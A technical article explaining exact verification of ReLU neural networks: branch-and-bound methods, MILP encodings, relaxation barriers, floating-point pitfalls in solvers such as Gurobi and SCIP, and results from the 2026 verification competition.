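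To decide only the sign, one starts B at 0 instead of infinity and stops at the first negative value. If the loop finds none, it must run until the list is empty, because a remaining case with a lower bound of −ε/2 could still contain a counterexample. Step 6 now discards every case whose lower bound is 0 or more, so this tests f ≥ 0, whereas the property is f > 0. Bunel and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids this problem by adding the constraint f ≤ 0 to the relaxation and discarding a case only if no solution remains.

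### Reluplex and Planet as special cases

Reluplex and Ehlers's verifier Planet came from research on logic solvers, but Bunel and colleagues show that both are forms of branch and bound that decide the sign of a minimum.

Reluplex looks for a counterexample by repairing a candidate solution. It first satisfies the linear constraints and then fixes the violated ReLU equations one at a time, which may break linear constraints again. Consider the earlier toy network, y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with the property y > −5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, then sets the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 4 to reach y = −5. To make the second ReLU consistent, it raises that unit's pre-activation to 4. It then restores the linear constraints by setting x₁ = x₂ = −2, which makes the first pre-activation −4 while its output is still 1. Such repairs may never end, so Reluplex splits any ReLU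 it has fixed too often. In the worst case, it splits every ReLU and solves a linear program for each activation pattern.

Reluplex computes its lower bounds using y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u, which replaces the triangle's sloping upper side with a horizontal line. In the running example this gives a bound of −0.9, no better than the interval bound.

Planet uses the full triangle. On the toy network, the two upper sides add up to 4 for every input, so y ≥ −4, which proves the property without a split. When a split is necessary, Planet fixes the ReLUs as on or off one by one using a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false assignments satisfying a logic formula. After each choice, Planet checks whether the linear program still has a solution. Like Reluplex, it records combinations of choices that led to a contradiction and avoids them later. Ehlers notes that Planet has no specialised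 rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Each split can turn one case into two, so k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. The number of cases the algorithm has to examine depends partly on the margin, because it can discard a case only when the case's minimum is larger than the *relaxation gap*, the difference between that minimum and the lower bound.

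Adding up 40 copies of the running example, each with its own input, makes this concrete:

F(x₁, …, x₄₀) = f(x₁) + … + f(x₄₀), with c = 0.80025.

The minimum of F is 0.01, so the property F > 0 holds. Before any split, the triangles put each copy's minimum about 0.15 too low, and the total bound is −5.99. Splitting a copy at 0 makes its bound exact. The left half then contributes about 0 to the total and the right half about 0.3, while each unsplit copy still contributes about −0.15.

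After 20 splits, a case with nine or fewer right halves still has a negative bound. There are 431,910 such cases, and adding two copies to the network roughly doubles the corresponding number halfway through the splitting. Changing the order of the splits does not help, because the copies are all alike. But with c = 0.96, the minimum is 6.4 and the first bound is 0.4, so no split is necessary.

The cases with minima near zero are the last to be resolved. Always taking the right half gives a positive bound after 14 splits, while always taking the left half, which keeps the true minimum at (−1, …, −1) in the region, requires all 40. If f* is exactly zero, splitting ReLUs still ends once every ReLU is fixed, but repeatedly halving the input ranges may never end.

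Minimising each copy separately would solve this problem immediately, so the explosion here comes from the method rather than the network. But the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to choose splits and bounds that works for every network.

### The big-M encoding

A verifier can also leave the splitting to a general-purpose solver by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The usual encoding gives each undecided ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

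y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the constraints force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. If δ = 1, they force y = z and z ≥ 0, so it is on. The name "big-M" comes from the large constants, here u and −l, that make a constraint irrelevant in one of the two cases.

The solver begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from the inequalities leaves exactly the triangle, so the first bound in the running example is again −0.05. The solver then improves this bound by branch and bound on the δ variables.

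The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, but loose values weaken the first bound. If the only known range for each of the first two pre-activations is −2 to 2, the upper sides become p ≤ (2 + x)/2 and q ≤ (2 − x)/2, and the bound falls from −0.05 to −0.95. Loose ranges can also make a ReLU look undecided when it is not, which adds an unnecessary δ. In deep networks, loose ranges in one layer produce looser ranges in the next. Solving two smaller linear programs for each ReLU gives tighter values of l and u, but a large network can have millions of ReLUs.

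Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, call an encoding *ideal* if the δ variables are all whole numbers at every corner of its linear relaxation. The big-M encoding is ideal for a single ReLU whose input is one variable. But even if each unit's encoding is ideal, the network's may not be. In the running example, all three ReLUs have ideal encodings, yet the combined bound is 0.15 too low.

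### Barriers for relaxations

Tighter relaxations could reduce the need for splitting, but there are limits to how tight they can be. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave an early result on these limits in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They studied relaxations that replace each nonlinear layer separately, using only a range for each pre-activation. For ReLUs, the triangle is the tightest relaxation of this kind.

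Some verifiers had instead used *Lagrangian duality*, which keeps the ReLUs exact but allows the equations linking the layers to be violated. It adds each violation, times a multiplier, to the quantity being minimized. Any choice of multipliers gives a lower bound, and the verifier searches for the multipliers that give the highest one. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound obtainable this way equals the triangle bound for the same ranges. Their theorem assumes that no two units in a nonlinear layer share an input, which is always true of ReLUs applied to separate pre-activations.

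They also measured the barrier's effect in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. One network for recognising handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 100 units and was trained partly on images altered to cause errors. A MILP solver with a one-hour limit showed that pixel changes of up to 0.1 could cause errors on between 16.25% and 34.37% of test images. The best triangle bound showed only that the figure was at most 61.59%. For a network of the same shape trained to have tight relaxations, the exact figure was 14.45% and the triangle bound was 17.24%. The gap therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

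Networks that compute the same function can have different triangle bounds. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which functions can be computed by a network for which the triangle gives the exact minimum and maximum on every input box. Every convex and every monotone piecewise-linear function of one input has such a network. They left the question open for other one-input functions, such as the running example.

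With two inputs, the answer is no even for max(x₁, x₂), which is naturally written as the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output 0.5 at the corner (1, 1), so the upper bound is 1.5 instead of 1. If the property is 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂) > 0, the true minimum margin is 0.2, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.3.

Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. In any such network, some point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. They simplify the network there to a single ReLU without loosening its triangle bound, which leaves the natural network and its error. The triangle bound fails even though the exact maximum over a box is easy to find by evaluating the function at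 the corner where both inputs are largest.

*Multi-neuron* relaxations use inequalities that link several ReLUs. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) consider the tightest such relaxation that works one layer at a time. This relaxation computes the convex hull of each whole layer, however much computation that takes, but adds no inequalities between non-adjacent layers.

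Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If one of them is zero, the output is also at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1. But the first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the convex hull must contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. After subtracting ½ from the output, the true minimum is ½ and the tightest layer-by-layer bound is −½.

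Mao and colleagues prove that for every input polytope containing more than one point and every number T, some ReLU network has a layer-by-layer bound at least T below its true minimum. They make this gap large by scaling up the last layer, but they also prove that the relative error can be arbitrarily large.

A second theorem covers relaxations that treat many consecutive layers together. Even if a relaxation computes the exact convex hull of every block containing 99% of the layers, or any other fixed fraction below 100%, some network has an arbitrarily large gap. To build such a network, one takes an example like the one above and inserts layers that pass their inputs through unchanged, until no block can link the two halves. The theorem does not apply to the hull of the entire network, which always gives the exact minimum but is as hard to compute as the original problem. Mao and colleagues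 formalised all their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

The proofs of these theorems start with a fixed relaxation and then construct a network for which its bound is not exact. If we can rewrite the network instead, the layer-by-layer relaxation can always be made exact. In the example above, we could replace the output g with 1 + ReLU(g − 1), which has the same value for every permitted input. Since a ReLU is never negative, the relaxation then gives a lower bound of 1, which is the exact minimum. But writing this network requires knowing the minimum beforehand, and Mao and colleagues' general construction has the same drawback.

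### Cutting planes and their price

A less circular way to improve a relaxation is to add *cutting planes*, or cuts. These are inequalities that hold for every genuine solution but exclude the current solution of the relaxation. In the running example, 2p + q − 2r ≤ 1 holds for every x between −1 and 1. The relaxation's solution p = 0.75, q = 0.25, r = 0 gives 1.75, so the cut excludes it. Rearranging the cut gives r ≥ p + q/2 − ½, and adding r ≥ 0 gives 2r ≥ p + q/2 − ½. Therefore

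f = 0.9 − p − 0.8q + 2r ≥ 0.4 − 0.3q ≥ 0.1,

because q is at most 1. One extra inequality proves the property without a split. Adding the same cut to each of the 40 copies in F gives the exact minimum of 0.01, again without splitting. The difficulty is finding the right cuts, since F has 120 ReLUs and therefore 280,840 possible groups of three.

Cuts for one ReLU at a time are easier to find. The triangle depends only on the weighted sum z, not on the individual inputs. Anderson and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) the true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.25. The cut y ≤ 0.5x₂ removes this error. The error can grow with the number of inputs. For a ReLU that adds 50 inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle allows an output of 25 at a corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are −1. The true output there is 0, which is also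 the only value the convex hull allows.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) lists all the inequalities needed to describe this hull when each input has a known range. For max(x₁, x₂), they include y ≤ 1 − x₂, which corrects the upper bound from 1.5 to 1. This does not contradict the theorem of Baader and colleagues, which concerns relaxations that use only z. The two papers use "single-neuron" to mean different things.

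The full list for a ReLU with 50 inputs may contain up to 3 × 10¹⁵ inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues therefore start with the triangles, solve the linear program and look for an inequality that the solution violates. They can find the most violated one for each ReLU in time proportional to its number of inputs, then add it and solve again. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) extends this approach to other piecewise-linear units, including the step functions in networks that store values with only a few bits. Each round makes the linear program larger, so these cuts speed up verification only if avoiding splits saves more time than the cuts add.

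The single-ReLU cuts do not tighten the relaxation in the running example, because each ReLU has only one input and the triangle is already its hull. The barrier theorems still apply to cuts limited to a fixed number of layers, so a verifier that must decide every case also needs splitting. Mao and colleagues prove that when branch and bound uses the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, its worst-case number of final cases is never larger than with a single-neuron relaxation, and on one family of networks it is exponentially smaller. Their comparison concerns computing exact minima and assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every ReLU is fixed. A verifier that only has to determine the minimum's sign can stop earlier, so the theorem does not show how many splits the tighter relaxation would save it.

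## Why a solver's approximate optimum does not settle the sign

The bounds in the previous section assumed exact arithmetic, but most solvers round. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, describe a typical setup in which the verifier MIPVerify formulates a classifier's robustness check as a MILP and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. If the minimum Gurobi reports is positive, MIPVerify declares the network robust, but that minimum may differ from the true minimum f*.

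### What proves a sign

A proof needs a valid lower bound above zero, and a refutation needs a permitted input at which f is really below zero. The reported optimum v is the value the solver computed for the best solution it found, which guarantees neither. A better solution may exist, so v may not be a lower bound. The solution it found may also violate some constraints slightly, in which case v may not be the value of f at any permitted input.

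Solvers also report a lower bound, but they compute it with the same rounded arithmetic as v, so the distance between the two can misstate the error in v.

Even a proved error bound η, which guarantees that f* lies between v − η and v + η, does not settle the sign of f* when |v| ≤ η, because that range includes zero. For example, if v = 0.000001 and η = 0.000002, f* could be anywhere from −0.000001 to 0.000003. A smaller η may settle the sign, but if f* is exactly zero, no positive η is small enough.

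Several kinds of error separate v from f*, and they lead to different wrong verdicts.

| Source of error | Effect on the search | Possible wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping gap | The solver stops while a better solution may remain | v is positive although f* is negative |
| Feasibility and integrality tolerances | The solver accepts points that break the constraints slightly | False counterexample |
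| Rounding in case bounds, cuts or presolve | The solver discards a case that contains a real counterexample | False proof |

### Stopping before the bounds meet

Branch and bound stops when the difference between its upper bound B and lower bound L is within a set tolerance. If both bounds are correct, f* lies between them. With a tolerance of 0.001, a run can end with B = 0.0004 and L = −0.0005, so f* could be positive or negative. A program that checks the sign of B would declare the property true, so it should check the sign of L instead.

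Gurobi's default stopping rules rarely leave the sign of the minimum undecided. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, the solver stops when B − L is less than 10⁻⁴ times the absolute value of B, or less than 10⁻¹⁰. The relative rule cannot leave the sign undecided, because two numbers within 0.01% of each other have the same sign. If B is zero and L is not, Gurobi defines the relative gap as infinite, so only the absolute rule can end the run. The stopping gap can therefore leave the sign undecided only when B and L are less than 10⁻¹⁰ apart with zero between them, or when a user has chosen a larger absolute gap.

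Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* says the default gap is not zero because closing it completely often takes much longer and finite precision can cause problems. It also guarantees that the true optimum lies within the chosen gap of the returned solution, but this depends on L being correct. However, Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that for MILPs the company is "unable to provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal".

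### Tolerances and false counterexamples

A solver that rounds its arithmetic has to allow small constraint violations, because rounding alone would otherwise make it reject correct solutions. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the default limits on these violations.

| Tolerance | Default | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 10⁻⁶ | Violation of a linear constraint or of a variable's limits |
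| Integrality | 10⁻⁵ | Distance of an integer variable from the nearest whole number |
| Optimality | 10⁻⁶ | Violation of the test that a linear program's solution is optimal |

These values come from manuals written before version 14.0, which Gurobi released in November 2026.

If a verifier searches for an input with f ≤ 0, the feasibility tolerance lets the solver return one with f = 0.0000009. A property that holds with that margin can then appear false. The solver may also miss such points, because it accepts them if it finds them but does not look for them. Gurobi gives the example x + 10⁸y = −1, which has no exact solution when x and y must both be at least zero. An algorithm that sets y to zero gets x = −1 and reports that the problem is infeasible, while one that sets x to zero gets y = −10⁻⁸, which is within the tolerance. Presolve, which simplifies the problem before the main search,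 can also change the answer. If it fixes a variable at its limit, that variable can no longer violate the limit slightly, so the solver may report the same problem as feasible with presolve off and infeasible with it on.

A tiny violation can also grow as it passes through a network. Another of Gurobi's examples amounts to taking an input y between 0 and 10 and multiplying it by 10 in each of six successive constraints. The smallest possible output is 0, but the solver may accept y = −10⁻⁶, which makes the output −1.

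The big-M encoding of a ReLU has a similar weakness. Its constraints y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ) limit the output y correctly only if δ is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the pre-activation z has known bounds l = −10,000 and u = 10,000, and its value is −1. The unit is off and should output 0. But if the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero, the first constraint allows y to be as large as 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1, and the second allows up to 9,998.9. If f contains the term −y and its true minimum is 0.05, the solver can report a minimum of −0.05 and an input that appears to violate the property.

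The same thing happens to a unit that is on. With δ = 0.99999, its output can exceed z by 0.1. The error always makes the output too large, because the lower bounds on y, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, do not involve δ.

The error shrinks in proportion to the range, so u = 100 would limit it to 0.001. This is a second reason to compute tight values of l and u, besides the better relaxation. Lowering the integrality tolerance also helps, but Gurobi warns that this often slows the solver considerably and has limited success. An *indicator constraint*, which directly requires y = 0 if δ = 0, avoids the large constant, but it often takes longer to solve as well.

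The sign of v can be wrong even when v is larger than the tolerance, because a tolerance limits the violation of a single constraint, not the resulting error in f. In these examples, an error of 0.00001 in δ became 0.1 in y, and an error of 0.000001 in an input became 1 in the output.

False counterexamples are easy to detect. The verifier can evaluate the network at the reported input, after moving it into the permitted set if necessary. In the big-M example this gives y = 0 and f = 0.05 or more, so the counterexample is not real. However, this doesn't prove the property, because the solver may have missed a real counterexample. Suppose another case contains an input with f = −0.02. Once the solver has accepted the false value of −0.05 as its upper bound, it discards that case because it can't improve on −0.05.

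### Wrong lower bounds and false proofs

Errors in lower bounds are more dangerous, because the solver then returns no input to check. In the one-input running example with c = 0.79999999, the true minimum is −10⁻⁸, at x = −1. Single precision rounds this c and 0.8 to the same number, so a program using it computes a minimum of exactly 0 for the left half of the interval. If the program discards every case with a lower bound of at least zero, it discards the counterexample too and declares f ≥ 0 true. MILP solvers generally use double precision, which has much smaller rounding errors, but these can accumulate over many operations.

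Cutting planes can go wrong in the same way. The cut 2p + q − 2r ≤ 1, where p, q and r are the outputs of the example's three ReLUs, holds for every permitted input, with equality at x = −1. Suppose rounding changes the right-hand side to 0.9999999, and let c = 0.79999995. The true minimum is −0.00000005, but the rounded cut excludes x = −1 and limits q to 0.9999999 on the left half, which raises the minimum to 0.00000003. A solver with a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would still accept x = −1, because the violation is only 10⁻⁷, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ it would reject this real counterexample.

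Tightening the tolerances removes some false counterexamples but leaves less room for the solver's own rounding errors, so it is not a complete remedy. AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility*, a manual page for a modelling program that calls Gurobi, warns that with too low a tolerance the solver "may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible". A verifier searching for a counterexample treats "infeasible" as proof that none exists, so this error can produce a false proof.

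The optimality tolerance can also produce a lower bound that is too high. A linear program's solution is optimal if no small change to a variable would improve the objective. Gurobi accepts a solution when the remaining rate of improvement is at most 10⁻⁶ per unit. Suppose Gurobi is minimising 0.1 − 0.0000005x for x between 0 and 1,000,000. At x = 0 the rate of improvement is within the tolerance, so Gurobi may stop there and report 0.1, although the true minimum is −0.4. Measuring x in millions would avoid the error, because the rate would then be 0.5 per unit.

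Gurobi shows how scaling affects its solver using a linear program with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables, whose optimum is about −4,497.28. Multiplying the variables by random factors changes only their units, so the problem stays mathematically the same, but the solver did worse as the factors became more extreme. With factors of up to 10⁷, it found the same optimum but warned that its solution violated a constraint by 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped after 0.01 seconds and reported that the model was "infeasible or unbounded". In verification the inputs are bounded, which rules out "unbounded", so a program would treat this message as meaning that no counterexample exists.

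The usual explanation for such failures is *ill conditioning*, which means that small errors in the data or arithmetic can cause large errors in the solution of a system of linear equations. The condition number measures the worst amplification. In the rescaling experiment it rose from about 4 × 10⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁷ when the factors reached 10³, which can leave no correct digits in double precision. The solver still found the right optimum, so a large condition number means only that the answer may be wrong.

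### A minimum of exactly zero

The running example with c = 0.8 has a minimum of exactly 0, at x = −1, so the property f ≥ 0 is true and f > 0 is false. In floating-point arithmetic, the verdict depends on how the program obtained c. All three calculations in the table give 0.8 in exact arithmetic, but double precision gives three different results.

| Calculation of c | Computed minimum | Verdict on f ≥ 0 | Verdict on f > 0 |
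|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − 0.7 | 0 | True | False |
| 0.7 + 0.1 | −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | False | False |
| 2.2 − 1.4 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | True | True |

Only the first row has both verdicts right. In the second row, double precision stores 0.7 as a number slightly below 0.7. The sum then falls between two neighbouring floating-point numbers and rounds to the nearer one, which is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ below the number that represents 0.8.

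Whether this counts as an error depends on which network is under test. If someone computed c as 0.7 + 0.1 when creating the network and stored the result, the stored network has a minimum of −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The verdict is correct for that network but not for the one its designer intended.

Even without rounding, it is hard to distinguish f > 0 from f ≥ 0 with a solver. Linear programs use only non-strict inequalities, since minimising x subject to x > 0, for example, has no solution. To test f > 0, a verifier can search for an input with f ≤ 0. To test f ≥ 0, it must search for an input with f < 0, which a linear program cannot express. A common substitute is to search for f ≤ −t for some small positive t, but this misses any counterexample with a value between −t and 0. With a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the solver also cannot reliably distinguish f ≤ −t from f ≤ 0 unless t is larger than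 the tolerance.

If f* is zero, rounding every calculation downwards gives a valid lower bound, but usually one slightly below zero. A negative bound cannot prove even f ≥ 0, so the verifier then needs exact arithmetic.

### Near-zero minima exist for ordinary classifiers

Jia and Rinard prove that minima arbitrarily close to zero exist for almost any classifier. These cases are therefore not artificial, even though a trained network is unlikely to have a minimum of exactly zero on a given problem.

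Let g(x₀) be the smallest margin by which the network prefers some label t, taken over all permitted changes to the image x₀. Every piecewise-linear network is continuous, and small changes to x₀ move the set of permitted images only slightly, so g is also continuous. Jia and Rinard assume that the network robustly gives the label t to at least one image, so g is positive there. They also assume that the network does not give every image that label, so g is negative at some other image. If the first image is gradually changed into the second, g must take every value in between. Therefore, for any positive number E, however small, some image along the way has a minimum margin between 0 and E.

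The running example behaves in the same way. Suppose c = 0.56 and x can differ from x₀ by at most 0.1. When x₀ = −0.5, the minimum is 0.08, at x = −0.6. When x₀ = −0.7, the minimum is −0.08, at x = −0.8. When x₀ = −0.6, the minimum is exactly zero, and as x₀ approaches −0.6 from the right, the minimum stays positive but becomes arbitrarily small.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such problems occur. If the minima in a test set were spread evenly between −1 and 1, only about one in a million would lie within 10⁻⁶ of zero. But an adversary who can choose the image can look for one whose minimum is that close to zero.

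Some ordinary uses of a verifier also produce these cases. For example, a researcher may use bisection to find the largest change ε that a classifier can withstand. At this critical ε, the minimum is zero. In the running example with c = 0.56 and x₀ = 0, the critical value is 0.7, and near it the minimum is 0.56 − 0.8ε. Starting from the range 0 to 1, twenty bisection steps locate ε to within 10⁻⁶. By then the minimum differs from zero by less than 10⁻⁶, the solver's default tolerance, so the last digits of ε are unreliable.

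### Conditions whose minimum is zero by design

Some properties always lead to a minimum of zero. A Lyapunov function V must be zero at the system's resting point, and positive and decreasing elsewhere. The system does not move at the resting point, so V does not decrease there. Over any region that includes this point, the minimum of V and the minimum of its rate of decrease are both zero, so no valid lower bound on either can be positive.

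For example, let V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and let the system halve x at every step. Each step reduces V by D(x) = 0.5|x|, which is positive except at x = 0, so V is a valid Lyapunov function. But a solver that searches for a point with D ≤ 0 and has a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶ will accept any x within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of zero. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) describes the same problem in real verifiers, where points arbitrarily close to the resting point can appear to be counterexamples.

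The condition V = 0 at the resting point needs a separate test. *Hyperlyve* evaluates the network there. In exact arithmetic, this shows whether the condition holds, but a floating-point evaluation may return 10⁻¹⁷ when the true value is zero.

A common remedy is to exclude a small region around the resting point. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) excludes a ball to avoid underflow, which occurs when a result is too small for the number format. In the example, excluding all x with |x| < 0.01 raises the minimum of D to 0.005, far above the tolerance. If V starts at 1 or less and loses at least 0.005 per step, the system must enter the excluded region in fewer than 200 steps.

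What happens inside the excluded region remains unproved. A system that halves x outside the region but replaces x with −x inside it passes the same test, yet once inside it can jump between 0.005 and −0.005 forever. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), which uses a MILP solver, states that excluding a neighbourhood can, with some further conditions on the system, establish *practical stability*, meaning that the system ends up close to the resting point and stays close. It does not establish *asymptotic stability*, which requires the system to converge to that point.

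The shape of the excluded region also matters. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) excludes all states where V is below some constant, and argues that this is enough for most practical purposes if the region is small. A system that moves continuously cannot leave such a region, because V would have to rise at the boundary, where the verifier has proved that it falls. A system that moves in discrete steps could cross the boundary in a single step, so it needs a further check.

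Another remedy is to require a margin. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) requires V to change at a rate of at most −ε, rather than just below zero. This makes small numerical errors harmless, but no function can satisfy the condition at the resting point, where the rate is zero. The margin also rules out some valid functions. In the example, a margin of 0.01 fails whenever |x| is less than 0.02, although V decreases there as it should. The paper therefore analyses the neighbourhood of the resting point separately and derives a region in which V is guaranteed to decrease.

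Full convergence can still be proved with the right analysis near the resting point. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) writes the system's motion at distance r from the resting point as a power of r times a leading term that depends only on direction, plus an error that shrinks with r. Dividing by the power of r removes the factor that made the margin vanish. A solver can then check the leading term over all directions, and a separate calculation bounds the error close to the resting point. The solver checks the remaining region directly, which completes the proof.

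*Verifiable Error Bounds* instead uses a condition on second derivatives near the resting point. This does not carry over to ReLU networks, which have no second derivatives where a unit switches. A simpler argument works if V and the system are both piecewise linear, because D is then piecewise linear too. In a small enough box around the resting point, every piece touches that point, so D is proportional to distance along any straight line from the resting point to the surface of the box. If D is positive everywhere on the surface, it is positive everywhere inside except at the resting point. In the example, D(0.01) = D(−0.01) = 0.005, so two evaluations cover the whole neighbourhood. The verifier still needs an exact argument that D is zero at the resting point, but the remaining checks have a positive margin.

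### How often branch and bound makes a wrong decision

Mathematical examples show that these errors can occur, but not how often. Hoen and Gleixner (2024) measured their frequency in SCIP, an academic MILP solver, in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*. A solver can reach the right answer through wrong steps, so they checked the reason for stopping at every *leaf*, a case that the solver stopped splitting, rather than only comparing final answers. They used exact arithmetic where necessary.

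A solver may close a leaf because its linear program is infeasible, because its lower bound shows that it cannot improve on the best known solution, or because the linear program's solution already has whole numbers where required. The solver can be wrong about each of these. Hoen and Gleixner also separated *strong* errors from *weak* ones. For instance, they counted an error as weak if the solver discarded a leaf without justification but later found a better solution that justified discarding it.

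They set SCIP to use plain branch and bound and ran it on two existing collections of problems. One contains 57 problems that are easy for floating-point solvers. The other contains 50 problems chosen for numerical difficulty, such as coefficients of very different sizes. They ran each problem twice, the second time with its variables and constraints reordered, and allowed three hours per run for solving and checking. The table gives results for the original order.

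| | Easy problems | Numerically difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 57 | 50 |
| Problems with no wrong decision found | 55 | 25 |
| Leaves examined | 19,952,937 | 8,389,838 |
| Share of leaves with an error | 0.0002% | 0.0054% |

The counts of correct problems include some that ran out of time, 6 in the easy collection and 14 in the difficult one.

Hoen and Gleixner conclude that the overwhelming majority of SCIP's decisions are correct, and the error rates support this, at about 2 per million leaves for the easy problems and 54 per million for the difficult ones. But a proof that no counterexample exists requires every leaf to be correct, so the relevant figure for verification is the share of problems with at least one wrong decision, which was half in the difficult collection.

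Some wrong decisions do little or no harm to the result. On one easy problem, SCIP made 39 wrong decisions among 688,018 leaves and still found the correct optimum. On the other easy problem with an error, its answer was correct to about ten significant digits. But a wrong decision at a single leaf can ruin the answer. On the difficult problem alu10_7, SCIP accepted a solution at one of 811 leaves that no exact solution matched, and reported an optimum of 83. The true optimum, if the problem has a solution, is at least 1,243,230. On another problem, aim-200, SCIP wrongly declared one of 7,414 leaves infeasible and concluded that the whole problem had no solution, when in fact it has one with an optimal value of 200. If aim-200 had been a search for a counterexample, SCIP would have returned a false proof that none exists.

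Hoen and Gleixner then tightened SCIP's feasibility tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. This greatly reduced the number of slightly infeasible solutions, but some remained. The solver also had to examine many more cases, which took longer and created new opportunities for error. They could no longer verify the result on one problem.

These rates may not apply to neural network verifiers. Neither collection was built from verification problems, and the solver ran without cutting planes or advanced presolve, which commercial solvers use and which can introduce errors. But a big-M encoding with loose ranges has the widely varying coefficients that made some of the problems difficult.

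Such errors are also hard to find after the fact. One set of constraint multipliers can prove a lower bound for a linear program, but a MILP solved by branch and bound needs a separate argument for every leaf. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (Eifler and Gleixner, 2021) attributes the difficulty of analysing or repairing errors afterwards to the nonconvexity of these problems. Hoen and Gleixner could check millions of leaves only because they had recorded each decision as the solver made it. If a verifier saves only the final optimum, the information needed to check that optimum is lost.

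## Benchmark runs: how often verifiers reach a verdict, and how often it is wrong

### The first comparison

Bunel and colleagues made the first experimental comparison of exact verifiers in 2017, allowing each method two hours and one processor core per property. Their easier test set had 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most methods decided all of them in about ten seconds.

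The harder set had 188 properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex, the best tool at the time, decided 79.26% of them in two hours. Bunel and colleagues' branch-and-bound method decided 98.40% in one hour, and it reached 79.26% in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

The new method spent 1.81 seconds on an average case, about 1,200 times as long as Planet, because it recomputed the range of every ReLU after each split. The tighter bounds let it discard cases early, so it examined far fewer of them. Choosing each split with a quick estimate of the resulting bounds cut the number of cases by a further factor of ten.

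Bunel and colleagues also ran Gurobi on the problems, using a big-M encoding by Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake. On the aircraft networks, Gurobi was much slower with ranges from interval propagation than with ranges from the triangle relaxation, as the theory of that encoding predicts. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier today, uses a version of the encoding on smaller networks.

The aircraft networks are no longer a difficult test. Reluplex originally took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools decided all 186 properties in the competition's version of the benchmark, within a limit of 116 seconds each. All three ran on machines with graphics processors (GPUs), so part of the improvement comes from hardware.

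### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has taken place every year since 2020. Each *instance* consists of one network, one property and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The smallest networks had about a hundred parameters and the largest, the image classifier VGGNet16, had 138 million. Most of the networks used ReLUs, but a few also contained smooth functions such as the sigmoid. The time limit averaged 141 seconds per instance and ranged from 20 seconds in one benchmark to 20 minutes in another.

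α,β-CROWN came first. It computes fast linear bounds on a GPU and combines them with branch and bound and cutting planes. It proved 1,982 properties (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%) and left 208 (6%) undecided, and the organisers counted one of its answers as incorrect. Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108 correct verdicts. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 2,679 and 2,637.

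α,β-CROWN had also won the previous year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, credit it with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 refutations. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the totals do not measure progress.

Almost a third of the instances in the 2026 totals come from one benchmark, safeNLP, a set of small sentence classifiers with 128 ReLUs each. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 safeNLP instances and 91% of the instances in the other 23 benchmarks.

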